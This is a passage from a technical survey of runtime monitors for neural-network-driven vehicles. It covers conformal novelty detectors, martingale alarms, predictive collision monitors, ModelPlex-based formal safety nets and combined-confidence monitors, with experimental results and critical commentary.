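Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, a later detector from the University of Pennsylvania and its partners, use a slightly different formula:

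p = (|{i : α_i ≥ α′}| + 1) / (l − m + 1)

The extra 1 counts the new input as a member of the group. If 2 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, whereas the first formula gives 2/99, or about 0.02. The difference matters most when no calibration score is at least as large as the new one. The first formula then gives zero, which would break the next stage of the method, which divides by a power of p.

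The second formula also guarantees a limit on false alarms. If the new picture is a random draw from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so p falls below a threshold of 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any score, even a random number. The guarantee doesn't cover how many strange pictures the detector catches, which depends on how good the score is.

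### Scoring a camera image

Cai and Koutsoukos trained two kinds of neural networks to condense the training set. The obvious score, the average distance from the new picture to the most similar training pictures, would require the vehicle to carry the training set and search it for every frame.

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. After training on ordinary images, it rebuilds similar images well and strange ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the original and the copy:

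α′_k = ‖z_t − z′_k‖²

Here z_t is the image at time t and z′_k is its k-th copy. The encoder produces a range of plausible codes for each image. The software draws N codes from that range, which gives N copies, N scores and N p-values for a single frame.

The second kind, deep support vector data description, is a network trained to send every ordinary image to nearly the same point, c. A strange image should land further away, so the score is the squared distance from c:

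α′_t = ‖φ(z_t; W*) − c‖²

Here φ is the network and W* denotes its trained weights. A network could meet this training goal by sending every possible image to c, so the designers fix c in advance and leave out the parts of the network that would make this easy. The method gives only one score per frame, so the detector collects its N p-values from the last N frames.

### Adding up the evidence

If the monitor raised an alarm whenever a single p-value fell below 0.05, then at 20 frames a second it could raise a false alarm about every second, which is too often to be practical on a vehicle. The detector therefore combines many p-values using a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

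A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value p multiplies the fortune by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how bold the bet is. For ordinary inputs, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so this factor averages exactly 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. A run of strange inputs produces small p-values, which make the fortune grow quickly.

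With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5·p^(−0.5). A p-value of 0.03 multiplies the fortune by 2.89, so three such inputs in a row multiply it by about 24. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the fortune unchanged, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the inputs are ordinary and their p-values are independent, the chance that the fortune ever reaches 24 is at most 1 in 24.

The best value of ε depends on how strange the inputs will be, which nobody knows beforehand. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid the choice by averaging over all values:

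M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εp_k^(ε−1) dε

The product runs over the N p-values, p₁ to p_N. For three p-values of 0.03, M is about 18. This is less than the 24 from the fixed bet, but calculating M doesn't require guessing ε.

For the autoencoder, one more stage carries the evidence from frame to frame. It is a cumulative-sum test, a standard tool for detecting a lasting change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + M_{t−1} − δ), starting from S₁ = 0

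M_{t−1} is the martingale value from the previous frame. The allowance δ stops small values from adding up, and the monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. Because M can become very large, the experiments used its logarithm. One tested setting was N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156. If log M were 20 on every frame, S would rise by 14 per frame and pass the threshold after 12 frames, or 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second. The support-vector detector does not keep this running sum and raises an alarm as soon as log M for its window of frames exceeds τ.

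The theory assumes that the p-values are independent, but the autoencoder's N copies all come from one picture. If that picture is a little hard to rebuild, all N scores will be high together, and M will overstate the evidence. In one ordinary test run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it. The settings δ and τ have to keep such episodes from causing false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos chose them by searching for values that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so the false-alarm rate of the finished detector has to be measured.

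### Rain and painted lines in a driving simulator

The main test used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimates the distance from the camera image, and a second uses that estimate to control the brakes. The distance network was trained on 8,160 images with CARLA's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100, and another 2,040 images formed the calibration set. The network's average error on test images was 0.56 metres. In one run with heavier rain, which affected the camera images but not the tyres' grip, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped one.

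Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 and exceeded it in 92. The table shows the setting with the fewest false alarms for each detector and value of N. The delay runs from the moment the rain passed 20.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed | Average delay | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, N = 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
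| Autoencoder, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| Support vector, N = 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| Support vector, N = 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| Support vector, N = 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

The support-vector detector looks like the better choice. The autoencoder with 20 copies could not keep up with frames arriving every 50 milliseconds, even on a desktop computer with a graphics card. With 10 copies, it took nearly ten times as long as the distance network it monitored, which needed 3.9 milliseconds.

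The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the test was small. The paper gives the length of only one ordinary run, which lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 ordinary runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving, and a detector that averaged ten false alarms an hour would have about a one-in-eight chance of giving none. The delay also matters, because a car at 95 kilometres per hour covers 26 metres in a second, a quarter of the starting distance. However, the rain increased gradually, so for part of the delay there was little to detect.

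A second test used a network that steers a car directly from camera images. Other researchers had found that two black lines painted on the road at the right position and angle could lead such a car off course. Both detectors used only 633 images of unpainted roads, 127 of them for calibration. Cai and Koutsoukos report that their approach flagged the attack in all 105 episodes, but they give no false-alarm count for unpainted roads.

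### Other kinds of shift

Heavier rain is what statisticians call a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, tested two more. With x for the image, y for the true distance and P for probability, the definitions are:

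- Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each distance given the image, does not.
- Target shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) does not. The researchers left every distance between 15 and 45 metres out of the training data and then tested the car at all distances.
- Label concept shift means that P(y) stays the same but the relation between image and distance changes. Here the car in front was twice the normal size, so it looked closer than it was.

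They also changed the score. An autoencoder often fails to copy fine details that have no effect on the distance estimate, and the original score counts these failures in full. The new score weights each pixel's copying error by that pixel's relevance, r, to the network's output:

α = (1/HWC) Σ r^{h,w} (x^{h,w,c} − x̂^{h,w,c})²

H, W and C are the image's height, width and number of colour channels, and x̂ is the copy. The sum runs over every pixel (h, w) and channel c. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes r by tracing the output backwards through the network. The results below use 10 copies per frame and 50 episodes of each kind.

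| Shift | Plain score: false alarms | Plain score: missed | Weighted score: false alarms | Weighted score: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate (heavier rain) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Target (unseen distances) | not applicable | 11 | not applicable | 2 |
| Label concept (double-size car) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The plain score missed more than a fifth of the target shifts. These misses are worrying because the network makes large errors even though the picture shows an ordinary car at an ordinary distance. Weighting eliminated most of these misses but caused false alarms in 6% of normal episodes, likely because the car in front fills more of the picture as it gets closer, so more pixels count and the score rises. The weighting added about 5.5 milliseconds per frame. Cai and colleagues had also built the network's output into the detector but found no significant improvement over methods that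 use only the input.

Detection was harder on a set of airport images from Boeing, which Koutsoukos presented in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The detector was trained on 23,403 images of aircraft and ground vehicles, then tested on images of people, a category absent from its training data. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning that given a random image of a person and a random image of a familiar object, the detector would rate the person as more unusual about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful as a warning but far from the clean separation in the rain test. An unexpected person on a taxiway is also a more realistic case than a rain setting above 20.

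*Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes the design software used to build these detectors. An engineer builds the monitor in the same workflow that trains the network, and the software records which data went into each. The team's simulator evaluations also covered an autonomous underwater vehicle.

### A set of possible labels

The same machinery can check a network that puts names to things, such as road signs. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, built a monitor that outputs every label it can't rule out. It tries each label j in turn, computes how strange the image x would be as an example of that label, and turns the score into a p-value, p_j, as before. The output is the set

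Γ^ε = {j : p_j > ε}

In this formula, ε is the error rate the designer will tolerate and is unrelated to the gambler's bets. The true label's p-value is at or below ε only about a fraction ε of the time, so the set should leave out the true label no more often than that.

If the set contains exactly one label, the vehicle uses it. If it contains several, the monitor rejects the input and raises an alarm. An empty set means the image fits none of the labels well, which may be a sign of an out-of-distribution input.

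The score comes from a network that places images of the same sign close together and images of different signs far apart. In the cheapest version it is

α(x, y) = d(μ_y, v) / min_{i≠y} d(μ_i, v)

where v is the position the network gives the image, μ_y is the centre of the training images with label y, and d is distance. A score below 1 means that the image lies closer to the centre of label y than to any other. For one picture of a 60 km/h sign, a tolerated error rate between 0.1% and 0.4% gave the set {50, 60, 80}. Between 0.4% and 0.6% it gave {50, 60}, and from 0.6% to 1.24% only the correct answer remained. A stricter demand produces a longer list, and the vehicle can't act on a list.

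On a German collection of 43 kinds of traffic sign, with a tolerance of 1%, this version made errors on 1.2% of test images and rejected 8.7%. With a tolerance of 2%, it made errors on 2.5% and rejected 4.1%. Both error rates are slightly above the intended limit, but some excess is normal because the guarantee applies to an average over many possible calibration and test sets. In a speaker-recognition test, however, one configuration made 2.1% errors under a 1% tolerance, which is harder to attribute to chance. On data from a small wall-following robot, the error rate stayed within the 1% tolerance, but the monitor rejected 46% of the inputs. The traffic-sign monitor was fast, taking 0.6 milliseconds per image and 38 megabytes of memory, whereas a nearest-neighbour search on the raw pixels took 654 milliseconds and 8.9 gigabytes.

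*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) objects that the confidence level in this family of methods applies to the procedure as a whole, not to any particular answer. If a designer forces the procedure to return a single label, it can report very high confidence for an out-of-distribution input, because a common measure of confidence in one label depends on how implausible the others are. When a road-sign classifier is given a picture of a cow, every label is implausible, so the least implausible one can receive very high confidence. Boursinos and Koutsoukos avoid this problem by treating the empty set as a separate outcome, although that helps only if the input's score is high for every label.

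### Successive frames are not independent

Every guarantee so far assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Video breaks this assumption because each frame looks much like the one before. If one frame is slightly unusual, the next few probably are too.

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale computed over a whole drive would keep growing even on ordinary frames, so their support-vector detector uses only the last few frames. They argue that consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise over a short enough window. But the car in their test moves about 1.3 metres between frames, so a 20-frame window spans 26 metres of road. Although the detector worked in the simulator with that window, the random-noise assumption no longer explains why.

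In *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) tested a traffic-sign monitor with the error tolerance set at 1.7%. The error rate was 1.7% on shuffled single images but 5.6% on 30-frame videos of a car approaching a sign. Most of the errors came early in each video, when the sign was small and blurred. Their remedy is to wait until the monitor has produced the same single label k times in a row. Errors fell as k increased for most tolerances, but decisions took longer, and with a tolerance below 0.3% the monitor never reached one. Waiting is a practical fix, but it does not restore the guarantee. It also works only if later frames are clearer, so it helps when a car is approaching a sign but not when the lens is dirty.

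CODiT takes a more thorough approach and treats a short clip, not a frame, as the thing to score. Its designers train a network on ordinary clips that they have altered in a known way, for instance by playing them backwards, shuffling the frames or doubling the speed. The network learns to recognise which alteration it is looking at. It should do this well on ordinary clips and badly on strange ones, so its error serves as the nonconformity score. The detector applies n alterations to a new clip, gets n p-values, and combines them by Fisher's method:

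combined p = t Σ (−log t)^i / i!, with i running from 0 to n − 1

where t is the product of the n p-values. Three independent p-values of 0.03 combine to about 0.002.

Scoring clips also reveals failures that no single frame can show. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture, each frame looks ordinary. Kaur and colleagues tested this case in CARLA, and two autoencoder-based detectors that examine frames one at a time, including the one from Vanderbilt, did poorly. A car's sideways slide is also visible only across a sequence of frames. Kaur, Jha and colleagues' earlier *iDECODe* (2022) applied the idea of altered inputs to single images. Its method can also detect images that an attacker has manipulated.

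Even with clips, the guarantee is an average over drives. Because clips from the same drive resemble one another, a false-alarm rate of 1% per clip could mean one alarm in every hundred clips, or an alarm that never stops on one drive in a hundred. Both satisfy the formula, but they are very different for the vehicle's operator.

### Novel inputs that are harmless, familiar inputs that are misread

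A detector can work perfectly and still flag unusual inputs that don't lead to a failure. In the painted-lines test, the car crashed in 69 of the 105 episodes. In the other 36, the detector correctly flagged the lines, but the car drove on without crashing. If the alarm had triggered an emergency stop, about a third of the stops would have been unnecessary. Cai and Koutsoukos say that an out-of-distribution input does not necessarily lead to a large error, and they leave open how to identify the dangerous ones.

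Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, examined the same gap with a standard control exercise, in which a small neural network balances a pole on a moving cart. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass to produce motion that the network had not been trained on. In many of these settings, the motion was statistically far from the training data, but the network still kept the pole upright. On average, making the pole heavier or lighter barely affected the network's performance, while stronger gravity made it worse.

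The opposite error is more dangerous. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point to earlier findings that networks fail on some inputs that do resemble their training data, so that a novelty detector is at best a rough guide to the network's actual mistakes. They separate three conditions that a monitor might check, and use a network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image as their test case:

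- The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. If the design excludes fog, a monitor can check the visibility.
- The training distribution is what the network has actually seen. A snow-covered runway might be within the design domain but absent from the training images.
- The model's scope is the set of inputs on which this particular network is accurate enough. A clear picture of an ordinary runway can fall outside it for no visible reason.

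The Vanderbilt detectors cover the middle condition. For the last condition, Dario and colleagues list monitors that examine activity inside the network or check its outputs for oddities, such as an object that vanishes between two frames. A designer can reuse much of the same mathematics, but has to judge the monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. Dario and colleagues recommend using complementary monitors, which is sensible, although each one adds false alarms.

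### Predicting the violation directly

Lin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with CODiT's, drew a more radical conclusion from the pole. They argued that a monitor meant to prevent collisions should predict collisions instead of detecting novelty. Their monitor takes the vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings, and uses a neural network to predict the next five. It then computes a robustness value, ρ, by subtracting the required clearance from the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. If a car is predicted to come no closer than 1 metre to a wall and has to keep 0.3 metres away, ρ is 0.7. A negative value means the vehicle is predicted to violate the required clearance.

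The prediction may itself be wrong, especially in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor subtracts a safety margin C_t and raises an alarm whenever the predicted ρ is smaller than C_t. It sets the margin by looking back. Five steps later it knows what ρ really was, and it stores how far the prediction was too optimistic. C_t is large enough to cover a fraction 1 − δ_t of those past errors. After each step, the monitor adjusts δ_t by a rule called adaptive conformal prediction:

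δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

Here δ is the failure rate the designer will accept, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e_t is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure therefore lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δ_t by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one failure, so δ_t settles only when one step in ten fails. This argument holds regardless of where the data come from, which is a great advantage over the methods above.

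The guarantee, however, holds only in the long run. After T steps, the average failure rate can still differ from δ by as much as (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ)/(Tγ), where δ₁ is the starting value. In one of the two experiments, runs lasted at most 200 steps. With T = 200 and δ₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.905, which guarantees almost nothing. It takes about 10,000 steps to reduce the bound to 0.02.

A wide margin also causes false alarms. To counter this, the monitor saves the situations it predicted badly, sorts them into groups, and trains an additional predictor for each group. In operation it uses whichever predictor best matches the current situation.

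Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles. One was a tenth-scale car in a corridor, steered by a network that used 21 laser distance readings, some of which the researchers removed or corrupted. The other was a race car trained with one other car on the track and tested with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of violations the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were justified.

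| Method | Five laser readings missing: recall / precision | Noisy laser readings: recall / precision | Up to five other cars: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Fixed margin | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin and extra predictors | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

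The full method predicted at least 94% of violations in these conditions, on average 4.7 to 5 steps ahead out of a possible 5. But the extra predictors had already trained on data from the new conditions. The third row applies to a first encounter, and it shows that the monitor missed 44% of collisions when laser readings were missing. Precision is also a weakness, as about four in ten alarms on the race track were false.

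Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the vehicle's position, the map and the obstacles without error, an assumption that fails when the vehicle gets them from a camera and a neural network. Such a vehicle would still need a novelty detector to check its camera images, and the detector would combine fairly naturally with their method, which checks where the vehicle is going.

Work on both lines has continued in 2026. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticises the adjustment rule because e_t records only whether a violation occurred, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a head-on crash. It proposes a version that adjusts for the severity of each violation. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) has the gambler bet against the engineers' model of how the system moves. If the real system keeps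 doing things that are unlikely under the model, the gambler's fortune grows and the monitor raises an alarm. By pooling evidence from different situations, this monitor detected mismatches substantially faster in experiments than the two earlier approaches it builds on.

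## Checking whether the conditions for safe behaviour still hold

Neema's conditional evidence requires a monitor that checks the assumptions behind a proof or test campaign, rather than how unusual the camera image is. A wet road can affect a proof that a car stops in time even if the road looks ordinary to the camera, whereas an unfamiliar billboard has no bearing on the proof. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) gives friction, tyre condition and tyre responsiveness as examples of hypotheses a proof might need, and makes runtime monitoring partly responsible for tracking them.

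Three of the program's teams built monitors of this kind. HRL took the conditions from the equations of motion in a proof, the University of Pennsylvania from the assumptions behind a verification result, and the University of California, Berkeley, from simulated failures.

### HRL's check against a proved model

HRL's toolkit, ExACT (Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit), relies on the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Engineers describe the vehicle as a hybrid program, which combines the controller's step-by-step decisions with differential equations for the vehicle's motion between decisions. They then prove that no run of this program, however long, breaks the safety requirement.

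A tool called ModelPlex, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), then tests whether the real machine complies with the proved model. It derives two checks from that model:

- The controller monitor takes the measured state and the proposed command, and checks whether the model permits that command in that state.
- The model monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have got from the first to the second.

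*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which HRL's DARPA contract helped fund, illustrates the method with a robot driving straight toward a point d metres ahead. The robot's top speed is V, and its controller acts at least every T seconds. The robot may move only if d ≥ TV. If V is 2 metres per second and T is 0.5 seconds, it must be at least 1 metre from the point to move.

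The equation of motion is d′ = −v, so after t seconds the remaining distance should be d⁺ = d − vt, with t no greater than T. If the robot starts 5 metres away and drives at 2 metres per second for half a second, it should then be 4 metres away. If the sensors instead report 3.8 metres, the robot has travelled 1.2 metres, which would take 0.6 seconds under the model. That is longer than T, so the model monitor fails. The monitor can detect this mismatch without identifying the cause, which could be a downhill slope or a faulty motor.

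*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) writes the general condition as (ω, ν) ∈ ⟦α⟧, where ω and ν are the two measured states and ⟦α⟧ is the set of state pairs that a run of the model α can connect. ModelPlex does the difficult logic in advance and leaves a formula of arithmetic and comparisons. The vehicle only has to insert its measurements, which takes almost no computing time.

When either check fails, the vehicle takes a fail-safe action such as braking. The proof covers that action if the controller monitor's check failed, but may not if the model monitor's check failed, because the proof that braking works relies on equations that no longer match the vehicle's behaviour. A vehicle that starts sliding on ice should probably still brake, but the proof no longer shows that it will stop in time.

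No vehicle follows simple equations exactly, so the designers allow a tolerance. Bohrer and colleagues set it at 1 metre and tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator, with several conventional controllers and with amateur human drivers. The controller monitor rarely failed, at most 4.7% of the time. The model monitor failed much more often:

| Track | Best automatic controller | Hard-left, hard-right steering | Human driver |
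|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 8.2% | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 4.0% | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Wide curves, high speed | 66% | did not finish | 48% |

None of the runs violated the safety requirement, but on the fast track, at about 106 kilometres per hour, the full guarantee applied only about a third of the time even with the best controller. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to complying with the model on every track, which is hard to reconcile with the 66% failure rate on the fast track. They also assume perfect sensing.

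### What ran on the Polaris MRZR

The Army's test vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, already had a conventional path-following controller, but it was slow and its users said it felt "somewhat robotic". HRL wanted to replace it with a neural network that drove faster and more accurately, with a formally verified safety net around it. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues describe the progress towards this goal in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*.

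The network's task is to reach a waypoint with the right heading and without exceeding a speed limit. The two main parts of the proof show that a safe command always leaves the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state has at least one safe command until the vehicle reaches the waypoint. Together, they mean that safe commands never lead the vehicle into a state where every option is unsafe.

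The team first tried to describe the vehicle by its position and velocity, but the formulas became too large to handle. They switched to the centres of the tightest left and right turns the vehicle could make, l and r. If A and B are where those centres would be with the vehicle exactly on the waypoint and pointing the right way, the distance still to go is

√(|l − A|² + |r − B|²)

This distance combines the errors in position and heading. With a minimum turning radius of 5 metres, a vehicle on the waypoint but pointing 10 degrees off would have a distance of about 1.2 metres. The team trained the network by penalising both this distance and speeding. The proof took several person-months and was, as far as Kopylov and colleagues knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X.

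To make the proof manageable, the team treated the vehicle as a point that steers instantly on flat, even ground. A network trained in a similarly simple simulator reached over 99% of the feasible waypoints in simulation, but it drove the real MRZR badly because the vehicle's controls were slower and less accurate than the simulated ones. The planner also kept producing waypoints that the first proof classed as unreachable, so the team loosened the definition of a feasible waypoint and proved the theorems again.

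HRL then retrained the network in a much more accurate simulator, calibrated to the MRZR. On the real vehicle, the new network followed the path more closely than the old controller and got stuck less often. The Army's evaluators compared the new network to a student driver and noted that it sometimes accelerated too hard. However, the proof was still based on the simple vehicle. Kopylov and colleagues report that the safety net worked in the simple simulator but was "not yet applicable to the real vehicle".

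The live demonstration also included learned perception. According to DARPA, HRL first used its tools to find situations in which the AI might behave unexpectedly, and confirmed in simulation that they led to unsafe behaviour. It then had the MRZR follow a planned path and avoid obstacles. A learned component classified points from the vehicle's lidar (a laser scanner) as ground or non-ground, and the non-ground points marked the obstacles. HRL had verified that this component satisfied certain mathematical correctness properties. DARPA called it a significant improvement over a baseline system but published no figures.

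The neural controller and the verified lidar component ran on the real vehicle, while the proved safety net had worked only in simulation. DARPA also credits HRL with a monitor that measures the vehicle's deviation from the mathematical model, but reports no readings from the drive. Such a monitor should detect the mismatch between vehicle and model, but that doesn't help much if the mismatch is constant, because the vehicle would then always be in fallback.

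Later projects dealt with this problem by weakening the check. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the simulator differed so much from the proved model that the full model monitor would have switched the safeguard off in most states. The researchers kept only a check that the car was inside the proved safe region. This keeps the safeguard running but no longer tests whether the equations still describe the car.

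In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, also produced under HRL's contract, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) let a simulated racing car briefly break the proof's long-term condition. The backup controller steps in only when a second calculation, of all the positions the car could reach in the next moments, shows a possible collision. This should avoid many needless interventions. However, the team assumed the model was accurate to within its tolerance, so they too left out the model monitor.

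### Pennsylvania's combined confidence

HRL's monitors give a yes-or-no result. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) sought to estimate the probability that the guarantee still applies, partly because a vehicle often can't directly observe whether an assumption is true.

The first step is to verify the vehicle and its neural controller together. The engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, and a verification tool tries to prove safety for each. The boxes that pass make up the assumption. In the team's main example, a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. This is safe if two assumptions both hold:

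- A₁: the vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading are among those for which the proof succeeded.
- A₂: the vehicle is moving, and its sensors are behaving, as the model predicts.

Each assumption has its own monitor. The first is a particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses about the vehicle's position and heading and updates them with each measurement. If 90% of the weight is on guesses inside the verified region, the filter's output, M₁, is 0.9. The second monitor, whose output is M₂, tests whether the model could have produced the last four observations.

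These raw outputs are not yet reliable probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, over all the moments when it outputs 0.8, its assumption holds 80% of the time. To get closer to this, the team adjusts each output m using recorded runs for which the truth is known:

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c·log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

With c = −1, the output stays the same if d = 0, but an output of 0.9 drops to about 0.85 if d = 0.5. The weight λ sets how heavily overconfidence counts when the software chooses c and d, and λ = 0.5 is neutral.

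The last step is to combine the two outputs into a confidence that both assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues compared five formulas:

- Product: M₁M₂
- Weighted average: w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, where the weights add up to 1 and are inversely proportional to each monitor's variance
- Squared product: (M₁M₂)², a deliberately cautious version
- Logistic regression: 1 / (1 + e^(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)), with weights fitted to data
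- Sequential Bayes: C_{t+1} = C_t · P(M₁, M₂ | A₁ and A₂) / P(M₁, M₂), which updates the confidence C at each step

Logistic regression and sequential Bayes need recordings of both monitors running together. The other methods let separate teams develop and tune the monitors independently.

Suppose M₁ = 0.9 and M₂ = 0.7, with variances of 0.04 and 0.12. The product is 0.63 and the squared product is about 0.40. The weighted average, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, is 0.85. If the individual confidences are correct, 0.85 is too high, because the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.7, the probability that the weaker one holds.

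The theory reflects this difference. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors. The average calibration error of the product is then at most

max[4e₁e₂, √(Var(M₁)·Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

With e₁ = e₂ = 0.05 and the variances above, the limit is about 0.17. The corresponding limit for the weighted average is max[e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂, max(w₁, w₂) + e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂]. That limit is about 0.85 here, which is too high to be useful, and it can never be lower than 0.5.

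For safety, the worst overestimate matters more than the average error. When e₁ + e₂ ≤ 1, the limit on the product's overestimate simplifies to (1 + e₁ + e₂)²/4 − e₁e₂. In the example this is 0.30, so the monitor could output 0.55 when the true probability is 0.25. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, the limit is 0.25.

These results depend on several simplifications, most importantly that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. A storm that pushed the vehicle off course and disturbed its sensors could break this condition. Ruchkin and colleagues proved the limits only for the case of two assumptions.

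Another theorem limits the average error when the confidence is used to predict safety. The error is at most the sum of the combined monitor's calibration error, the chance that a run is safe even though the model can't explain it, and the chance that a run of the model is safe even though it violates the assumptions. If vehicles often stay safe after an assumption fails, low confidence is a poor predictor of danger. In the experiments, runs that violated the assumptions were still safe 6% of the time for the underwater vehicle and 18% of the time in the second case study, so the assumptions were fairly relevant to safety.

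That second study used the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car had to reach the top within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the verified model allowed. The team collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle, which sometimes had a stuck fin. The table shows results for predicting safety with neutral calibration. The last figure in each cell is the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance).

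| Monitor | Mountain car: average error / worst overestimate / area | Underwater vehicle: average error / worst overestimate / area |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ alone | 0.29 / 0.46 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.32 / 0.80 |
| M₂ alone | 0.24 / 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.32 / 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.11 / 0.18 / 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 / 0.47 / 0.74 | 0.19 / 0.42 / 0.81 |
| Squared product | 0.21 / 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.24 / −0.04 / 0.82 |
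| Logistic regression | 0.13 / −0.02 / 0.76 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.83 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.33 / 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.22 / 0.92 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, the product separated safe from unsafe moments only slightly better than the position monitor did, but it reduced the worst overestimate from 0.32 to 0.18. Sequential Bayes separated safe from unsafe moments best for the underwater vehicle but was badly overconfident for the mountain car.

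Penalising overconfidence more heavily, with λ = 0.8, eliminated the product's overestimates for the underwater vehicle but nearly tripled its average error, from 0.11 to 0.31. On the mountain car it barely changed the worst overestimate, because M₂'s estimates became less conservative where its confidence was highest. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety, which seems right given these results.

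### Berkeley's monitors learned from simulated failures

Both of these approaches start with a proof. For a large perception network such as TaxiNet, Boeing's runway-following system, engineers may know what the aircraft must do but not under which conditions the network will let it. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used Berkeley's VerifAI toolkit to learn those conditions:

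1. Engineers describe the possible scenarios in a language called Scenic. For TaxiNet these covered 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., different clouds and rain, and starting positions up to 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off its direction.
2. VerifAI samples scenarios, runs them in a flight simulator and checks each run against the safety requirement.
3. The software keeps only those features that the aircraft could observe reliably in operation. Torfah and colleagues advise leaving out the camera images and the network's own output, since these are what the monitor is supposed to check.
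4. It cuts the runs into short segments and labels each one by what happened soon afterwards.
5. A learning algorithm finds a rule that predicts the label from the features.

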